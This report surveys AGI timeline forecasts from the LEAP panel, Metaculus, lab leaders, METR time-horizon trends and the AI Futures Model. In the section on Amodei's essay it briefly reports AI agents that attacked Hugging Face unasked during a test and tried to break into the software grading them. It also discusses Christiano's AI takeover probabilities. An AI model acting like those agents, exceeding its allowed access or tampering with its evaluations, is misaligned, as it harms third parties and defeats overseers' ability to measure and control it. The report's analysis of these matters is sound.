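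Even under that assumption, the median expert expects the economies of rich countries to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gives a 10% chance of growth of 10% or more. Life expectancy in the United States would reach 95 years by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. These changes would be large, but modest for a world that has had superhuman AI for twenty years or more. Either the experts think that laws, infrastructure and human habits will hold AI back for a long time, or some of them did not fully accept the premise. Forecasts like these don't show how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

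### Resolution by panel vote

Scoring a forecast requires someone to decide what happened, which is simplest when the question depends on a published figure or an official act. In wave 9, the institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. The suspension was arguably the kind of event the question was about, but anyone can check the ruling against the criterion.

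No official act will probably mark the arrival of AGI, and nobody is likely to test one system against professionals in every occupation. The institute therefore has the panel itself judge whether AGI has arrived, which makes the forecast scoreable in principle. But the panel's current plan ends in 2028, so unless the institute extends it, the panel will not hold the vote that most of the experts were predicting.

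Because of the vote, the median of 2050 is for the year when most panellists agree that a system qualifies. This could be some years after the first system does, if the evidence takes time to accumulate or if people raise their standards as AI improves. A majority could also mistake an impressive system for one that qualifies and agree too early.

A dispute in 2025 showed how easily people confuse a forecast of a vote with a forecast of an event. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In the first edition of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would match that scenario most closely.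 But the 23% was a predicted share of a vote, not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win the election.

Yarrow Bouchard, an Effective Altruism Forum user, noticed the problem, and titotal explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to pick "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% likely to pick it if it isn't. She should then give a 36% chance (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2) that the panel picks "rapid". If she instead thinks the panel is 10% likely to be wrong in either case, the figure is 28%. Her forecast of the panel's choice matches her own 23% only if she trusts the panel completely or expects its errors to cancel out exactly.

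The institute's actual question was even harder. Suppose the same expert, who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, expects 86% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if not. Her best single answer depends on the scoring rule. titotal reports that the institute uses squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities (0.23 × 86 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35%). Under absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

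Few panellists are likely to have done this calculation during the survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what respondents were meant to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said on the forum that he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave their own chance of rapid progress, while others estimated a share of the vote, and there is no way to tell the two kinds of answer apart. The 23% is therefore poor evidence of how likely experts think very fast progress is.

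The institute corrected the report's wording, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended the method with the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that asking Bob what his peers will say separates his opinion from theirs and lets researchers reward him for accuracy. Karger also said the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but replied that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panellists will vote at random. titotal proposed asking for the expert's own probability first, then adding a question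 that can be scored.

The correction does not address Bouchard's further complaint that panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose. Even that scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. The 28% that the average expert assigned to "slow" may therefore partly reflect the views of panellists who expected much less progress.

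The AGI question in wave 8 avoids the worst of these problems because it asks for the probability of a majority, not the size of a vote. But the answer is still a forecast about the panel. If an expert thinks the panel is 10% likely to be wrong in either direction, an answer of 80% implies that she gives AGI an 87.5% chance before 2100. This adjustment is small compared with the differences between experts, so the 80% and 2050 figures remain usable as rough measures of what the panel believes.

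### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their predictions at any time. The site scores each user once the answer is known. It uses a list of tests that a single system has to pass, rather than a panel vote, to decide whether AGI has arrived.

For the weaker question, on "weakly general AI", the system has to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person in conversation. It also has to work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn to explore the video game Montezuma's Revenge with limited practice. For the stronger question, on "general AI", it has to pass a longer and more adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, and solve programming problems like those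 in job interviews.

Neither list requires a system to be able to do a person's job. Longterm Wiki summarises an analysis whose author cautions that a system could pass such tests and still not act independently enough to replace a human worker. The robotics test has the opposite problem, because an AI that outperformed every lawyer and accountant would not count as general AI if it could not also build the car.

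The table shows the median forecast on three dates and the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The first row is from the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

| Date | Weakly general AI | Middle half | General AI | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | December 2025 – March 2032 | July 2032 | – |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 – March 2032 | February 2033 | March 2029 – June 2041 |
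| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 |

Both medians moved more than six months later between February 2025 and June 2026. Over the next four months, the median for weakly general AI moved almost ten months earlier, and the one for general AI more than two years earlier. The median for weakly general AI is therefore just seven weeks earlier than it was twenty months before. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that opinion on weakly general AI had hardly changed, while one who compared only the last two rows would think that AGI was fast approaching. Writers who cite Metaculus should therefore give the date of the forecast and preferably an earlier value too.

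The history of the weaker question is another reason for caution. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date predicted in early 2020. January 2026 passed and the question stayed open. This is not much of a failure, because a median should be too early half the time, but the 25-year shift shows how unreliable the early forecasts were.

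In October 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that a system had met the weaker criteria by 23 September, more than a month earlier, even though the question was still open. Some may believe that an existing system would pass all the tests if anyone ran them, while others may not have updated old forecasts. For the first group, the remaining uncertainty is partly about when someone will run the tests and has little to do with how capable AI is.

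The site's forecasts don't always fit together either. Its users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. This is inconsistent because a superintelligent system should pass the tests for general AI. However, only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and the middle half of their forecast runs from 8 to 117 months. Adding medians from different groups is also even less reliable than multiplying LEAP's medians.

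The June values give the fairest comparison with LEAP, because wave 8 had closed only six weeks earlier. Metaculus users then put general AI in February 2033, and LEAP's experts put AGI in 2050. But LEAP's 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century and the Metaculus median is not, so the better comparison is with LEAP's unconditional date of about 2057. That widens the gap to about 24 years, though both forecasts are of something called AGI or general AI.

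Selection may explain some of the gap, because people interested enough in AGI to forecast it in their spare time probably expect it sooner than most. But LEAP's superforecasters, who are also practised generalists, gave 2047 and still expected rapid progress on software tasks. This suggests that the definitions account for much of the gap, and that forecasters expect AI to pass a fixed list of tests much sooner than they expect it to outperform strong professionals in every office job. How much of the gap remains after the summer of 2026 is unknown, because LEAP's experts gave their dates before the Metaculus medians moved.

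## Dates given by laboratory heads and prominent scientists

In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He said he held this view reluctantly. He gave this forecast while LEAP's experts were still answering the survey that produced their 2050 date, which is for a different event.

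Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives dates for "powerful AI", which he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer and the internet as a remote worker does. He calls many copies of such a model a "country of geniuses in a data center". He gave a probability for such a country in a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026).

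OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This target does not indicate how likely OpenAI thinks it is to succeed.

Two scientists have recently given warnings that cover about three years. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November, which 80,000 Hours published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He gave more figures on Patel's podcast, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). The other is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year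 Warnings* (Myle, 2026) relays press reports of what Hinton was preparing to tell a summit in Dublin, so it is weak evidence of his exact view.

For comparison, the table includes two people who do not run AI companies. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives his full probability distribution over AGI dates in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave Patel a later date than most of his former colleagues would give.

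| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 | Clark |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years, possibly within a few | Zvi Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI, reported November 2026 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028, no probability | The Indian Express |
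| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, if development does not slow | Zvi Mowshowitz |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years | Christiano |
| Hinton, November 2026 | AI that kills people | "Meaningful" risk within roughly three years | Myle |
| Alexander, undated | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Astral Codex Ten |
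| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away | Interview with Patel |

In October 2025 Karpathy put AGI a decade away, which means 2035. This is a year after Alexander's date and fifteen years before LEAP's median, though Karpathy has a reputation as a sceptic. Much of the public argument about early AGI is among people who all expect it sooner than the LEAP panel does.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence no matter how large companies make them. Their argument doesn't by itself imply a date for AGI, because somebody could find a better method next year or in thirty years.

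### Christiano's numbers

Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, while a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. He would put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He expects them to be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high. He told the audience that he has no quantitative model or set of comparable past events, so any number is a subjective opinion.

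On the podcast he said the risk of losing control in the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed. These figures are roughly consistent. If there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year, and a one-in-two chance that it then leads to a takeover, the chance of a takeover is about 17%, though some takeovers would come after the year ended.

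Paul Christiano's views have changed quickly. In 2023 he gave probabilities of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, though not necessarily for the same milestone (Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*). In September 2026 he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). By November he had raised the one-year figure to around 10% and the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds, with low confidence.

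Part of his evidence is a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. He said AI systems now complete about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He also argues that AI brought more progress in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and asks what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks the two fields are alike in many ways, and companies invest more in automating AI research. He concedes, though, that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, while mathematicians can check a proof without running a large experiment. The comparison therefore makes a sudden acceleration plausible but doesn't show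 that it is likely.

His short-term dates are also imprecise. In the first lecture he saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months, and in the second, a day later, within six to 18 months. It is safer to cite him as saying the danger could be near than to treat either range as a deadline.

### We Must Pace the Frontier

The most influential recent statement by a laboratory head, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), gives no date for AGI. In it, Amodei asked AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that this, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control these systems.

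His other reason was an incident in July, when a large group of AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test by OpenAI. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to break into the software that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable group with similar motives could, within six to 12 months, take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no probability, so this cannot be scored as a forecast.

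The essay also names the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Disinformation is not on that list.

Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, permanently, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee are his precedent. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
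2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he does not want training to stop. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. Now, he argues, even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers use the time well and slower companies keep their lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports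 that, to protect that lead, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and secure models better against theft.

His rivals mostly responded warmly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Altman's only concrete promise was to admit outside evaluators, the plan's first step, which doesn't limit how fast any company develops AI.

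Musk's version would change even less. He said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That might reduce misuse by customers, but it would not slow the acceleration that worries Amodei, because companies can use AI systems internally to help build their successors without ever selling them.

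Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. These objections matter more than the friendly replies from other companies because the second and third steps need governments.

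In November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies had somewhat weakened even the first step by withholding full employee-like access from the evaluators to protect their intellectual property.

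### What insiders can see

Staff at AI companies see the newest models first, which could justify their earlier dates. Amodei's claim about speed is an unusually good test of this because METR was examining Anthropic's internal data when he made it. METR's researchers worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published their report on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate also led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast forward. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. These findings broadly support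 the claim Amodei had made two months earlier.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to maintain after including the unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and including the newer models raised it to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

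Yet those models put insiders only months ahead of the public, which helps them predict the next year but tells them little about whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. METR also measured how fast AI is improving, not how far away AGI is. Two people can accept every number in its report and still disagree by fifteen years about when AGI will arrive. If the doubled pace lasts, someone who thought AGI was ten years away at the old pace should now say five, and someone who thought it was forty years away should say twenty.

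Insiders can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. An insider who extrapolated from their own working day could easily predict AGI much too early.

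Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

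Clark says he reached his 60% using only publicly available information, which anyone can examine, so his position at Anthropic adds less to that forecast than readers might assume.

### Who gains from an early date

An early date is useful to a company that sells AI because it suggests to investors that the product will soon be worth far more, and to researchers that the company is doing the most important work. A company's call for a slowdown sounds more sincere because it seems to go against the company's interest.

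Critics of Anthropic don't accept this. In June 2026 the company, then valued at $965 billion, filed confidentially to go public, and days later it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its competitors agreed. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the old accusation of "doom marketing", or advertising a product by calling it dangerously good. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses the commercial considerations behind the proposal and notes that observers had linked it to the company's valuation. By November, Anthropic was planning to list its shares within weeks.

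Whether a slowdown would hurt Anthropic depends on who else has to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. A company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff. If everyone slowed down together, the leaders, including Anthropic, would stay in front, and Amodei writes that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic therefore risks little by asking for a joint slowdown that may never happen, and the request alone is weak evidence of what Amodei privately believes.

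Warning about AI can also help a company hire, by giving it a reputation for caution. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He offers this as proof that good behaviour spreads through the industry.

Some of his requests are harder to explain as marketing. He wants US states to be free to regulate more strictly than the federal government, and he opposes any law that would shield AI companies from liability for harm caused by their carelessness. A company that only wanted publicity before a share sale would have little reason to ask for more exposure to lawsuits. Anthropic's share sale also doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff have issued similar warnings. Several of them signed a July petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and one, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to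 a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

Christiano runs a non-profit research centre, and Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. But Christiano was already running the centre in 2023, when he gave AI only a 15% chance of reaching his milestone by 2030, so the same incentive cannot explain why his dates have moved so much since. He has also sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation since September, and slowing down is hardly in OpenAI's commercial interest.

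Those on the other side have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so Huang would lose business if they trained fewer. His opposition doesn't show when he expects AGI, since someone can expect it very soon and still want to race. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that is developing a different kind of AI, and his pitch to investors is stronger if they believe large language models are a dead end. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising those models, which would make it harder for him to change his mind. Karpathy, who was running an education start-up when he gave his date, had less of an obvious reason to prefer a late one.

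LeCun and Amodei may have started their companies because they believe their own forecasts, LeCun that current methods will fail and Amodei that they will succeed. People usually invest their money and careers in what they already believe, so a stake in a forecast is poor evidence that the forecast is insincere. The stake is a better reason to ask for data that someone else can check. So far, Anthropic has let METR see far more of that data than it has let METR publish.

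## Forecasts built from measured trends

Some forecasters measure how fast AI has improved, fit a trend and extend it. They most often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Scores on ordinary AI tests are hard to extrapolate because systems soon score close to 100%, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by combining three sets of tasks and putting them all on one scale, the time a human expert needs to complete each task.

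METR's first study, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and 13 models from the years 2019 to 2025, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). The easiest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a suspicious file. The longest take about eight hours, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. METR found that the longer a task takes a person, the less often a model succeeds at it, and it fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

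p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). These two points imply a k of about 0.58, and on that curve the model would succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon can therefore still fail at many tasks shorter than five hours. All these task lengths measure how long a person would take, rather than how long the model works.

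METR then plotted each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, failed every task that takes a person more than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period, and faster in 2024. METR calculated that if the trend continued, the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between late 2028 and early 2031.

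### From twelve hours to a working month

Progress since then has been faster. With a doubling every seven months, the best model of February 2026 would have had a horizon of a little over three hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, at about 12 hours. (METR had revised its tasks in January, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable.)

Going from 12 hours to 167 means multiplying by 13.9, which takes 3.8 doublings. The date then depends on how long a doubling takes:

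| Doubling time | Basis | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Anthropic's 2026 estimate | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 25 months | Early 2028 |

The choice of trend matters more here than the starting point. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 6 hours rather than 12, the forecast needs one more doubling, which adds 3 to 6.5 months. Choosing the slowest trend over the fastest adds 14 months. The horizon data don't show which trend to use. The recent trend is based on fewer models, but the long one includes years when companies were training very different systems.

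Even the latest of the three dates falls before the range METR gave in 2025. But a model with a 50% horizon of a month still fails half the time on tasks of that length. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 was about eleven times shorter than its 50% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If future models keep the same gap, they will reach an 80% horizon of a month between November 2027 and the end of 2029. Whether 50% is good enough depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. A programmer with good automatic tests can discard the failed attempts, but a client who receives a month's legal work may not find out whether it failed until much later.

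METR's tasks also contain less of the ambiguity, strategic decisions and dealing with others that real work often involves, as Infobae notes. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the study provided little evidence about AGI, and that many readers had wrongly taken it as confirmation that AGI was less than five years away. It did consider the study evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That argument now holds up less well, because it relied on the slow trend, and models have since improved faster than that trend.

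METR is also running out of hard tasks. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of about 16 hours, and METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has few that take longer than 16 hours. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 had already extended beyond 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of data. Measuring a horizon of 167 hours would require dozens of tasks that each take an expert a month or more. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take more than eight years of expert labour. Unless METR finds a method that takes less labour, January 2027 could pass without anyone knowing whether the fastest extrapolation was right.

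### The AI Futures Model

A straight extrapolation also assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing at the same rate. The AI Futures Project built its *AI Futures Model* (2025) to avoid that assumption. It simulates the causes of progress to estimate when AI will take over the programming at an AI company, and then the rest of the company's work.

The project considered other trends first. One old method is to estimate how much computing the human brain does and when AI developers will have as much. Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 version, which estimated the computation needed to train a brain-like system, gave a median of 2050. A simpler method is to extrapolate AI companies' revenue. At the end of 2025 it was around $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would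 reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gives this some weight but concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

The model's inputs are the computing power available for training and experiments, the number of human researchers, and the work AI systems do alongside them. The model combines training compute and software improvements into a single quantity called effective compute. If better methods let a company train an equally good system with half the computing power, its effective compute has doubled without it buying more chips.

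The model's first stage estimates when an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole programming staff, will arrive. The original version starts from METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon such a system would need, then adjusts that trend. Growth in compute and staff may slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy and money, which makes the date later, while AI's own contribution to research makes it earlier. The authors also think each doubling of the horizon may be easier than the last, since a system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

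The weak point is the guess about the required horizon, because nobody knows whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of a month or several years, or whether any finite horizon is enough. So in the summer of 2026 the project added another way to estimate the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making them 2 times as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. By these estimates, the speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

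That calculation is easy to follow, but its result depends heavily on the first number. If AI already made programmers four times as fast, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the wait would be 13 months. If the speed-up were only 4%, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo finds plausible, it would be 44 months. He was struck that time horizons, programming speed and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three, and the project's authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

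The second stage is about research judgement, which the project calls "research taste", the ability to choose good directions, pick the experiments worth running and learn the right lessons from them. A company with an Automated Coder can set up experiments much faster but still has limited computing power to run them, so it eventually gains more from running better experiments than from coding more of them. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose judgement matches that of the best human researcher. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's judgement already is when coding is automated, and how quickly that judgement improves.

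In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better AI does more useful research, but research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities takes 12 months, and each doubling lets AI do twice as much useful research while the next doubling requires only 1.5 times as much. The next three doublings take nine, about seven and five months, and any number of doublings would fit within four years, though physical limits would stop the series well before it ended. If each doubling instead lets AI do only 1.5 times as much research while the next requires twice as much, the doublings take 12, 16 and then 21 months, and the acceleration dies out. The model's simulations include both outcomes, from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that dies out until companies obtain more computing power.

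Only some of the numbers in the model come from measurements. The forecasters guessed the rest, so they run the model many times with different values. They then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025 the model, with Eli Lifland's settings, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2085 or later. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow it within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

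### How the dates moved

In 2025 the project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them sharply earlier. It also changed its milestones, so the rows below are not strictly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
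| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because it had improved its model and only partly because of new evidence. The main correction was to its earlier estimate, from the time of *AI 2027*, of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate programming completely, which the project had decided was too high. Kokotajlo accepted the new model, although he still felt intuitively that the milestone was no more than five years away.

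The AI Futures Project reported that by April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved about a year and a half earlier. The summer update changed little. In November, all the forecasters on the team put SAR in 2027, although it is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland's previous median for SAR was around 2030.

The November change reversed the previous year's correction. In December, the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming, and METR's study of Anthropic examined that same speedup. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported. Lifland calculated that, if METR is right, AI's effect on the pace of research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In the summer, the project had judged that actual progress was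 behind that scenario.

The forecast moved three years later and then three years earlier within 12 months, which shows how much it depends on one quantity, the effect of today's AI on the speed of research. Such large revisions don't necessarily make it a bad forecast, because people should change their minds when they get surprising evidence. But anyone who doubts METR's estimate of that effect has reason to prefer the project's older dates.

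### What METR found at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Tom Cunningham and three colleagues at METR estimated the doubling that led the AI Futures Project to revise its dates. They considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

The doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR got its figure of 1.9 by comparing how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before then.

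A ratio like this depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9. But if the earlier rate was unusually low, and 13 points would have been normal for a company like Anthropic, the ratio falls to about 1.5. Infobae reports that METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on others. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because Anthropic is still automating more of its research.

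To find the cause, METR looked at about 15 interviews, staff surveys, computing budgets, each team's code output, and records of who had contributed to which advances. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. If AI now accounts for 80% of a doubling of Anthropic's pace, as METR guessed, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

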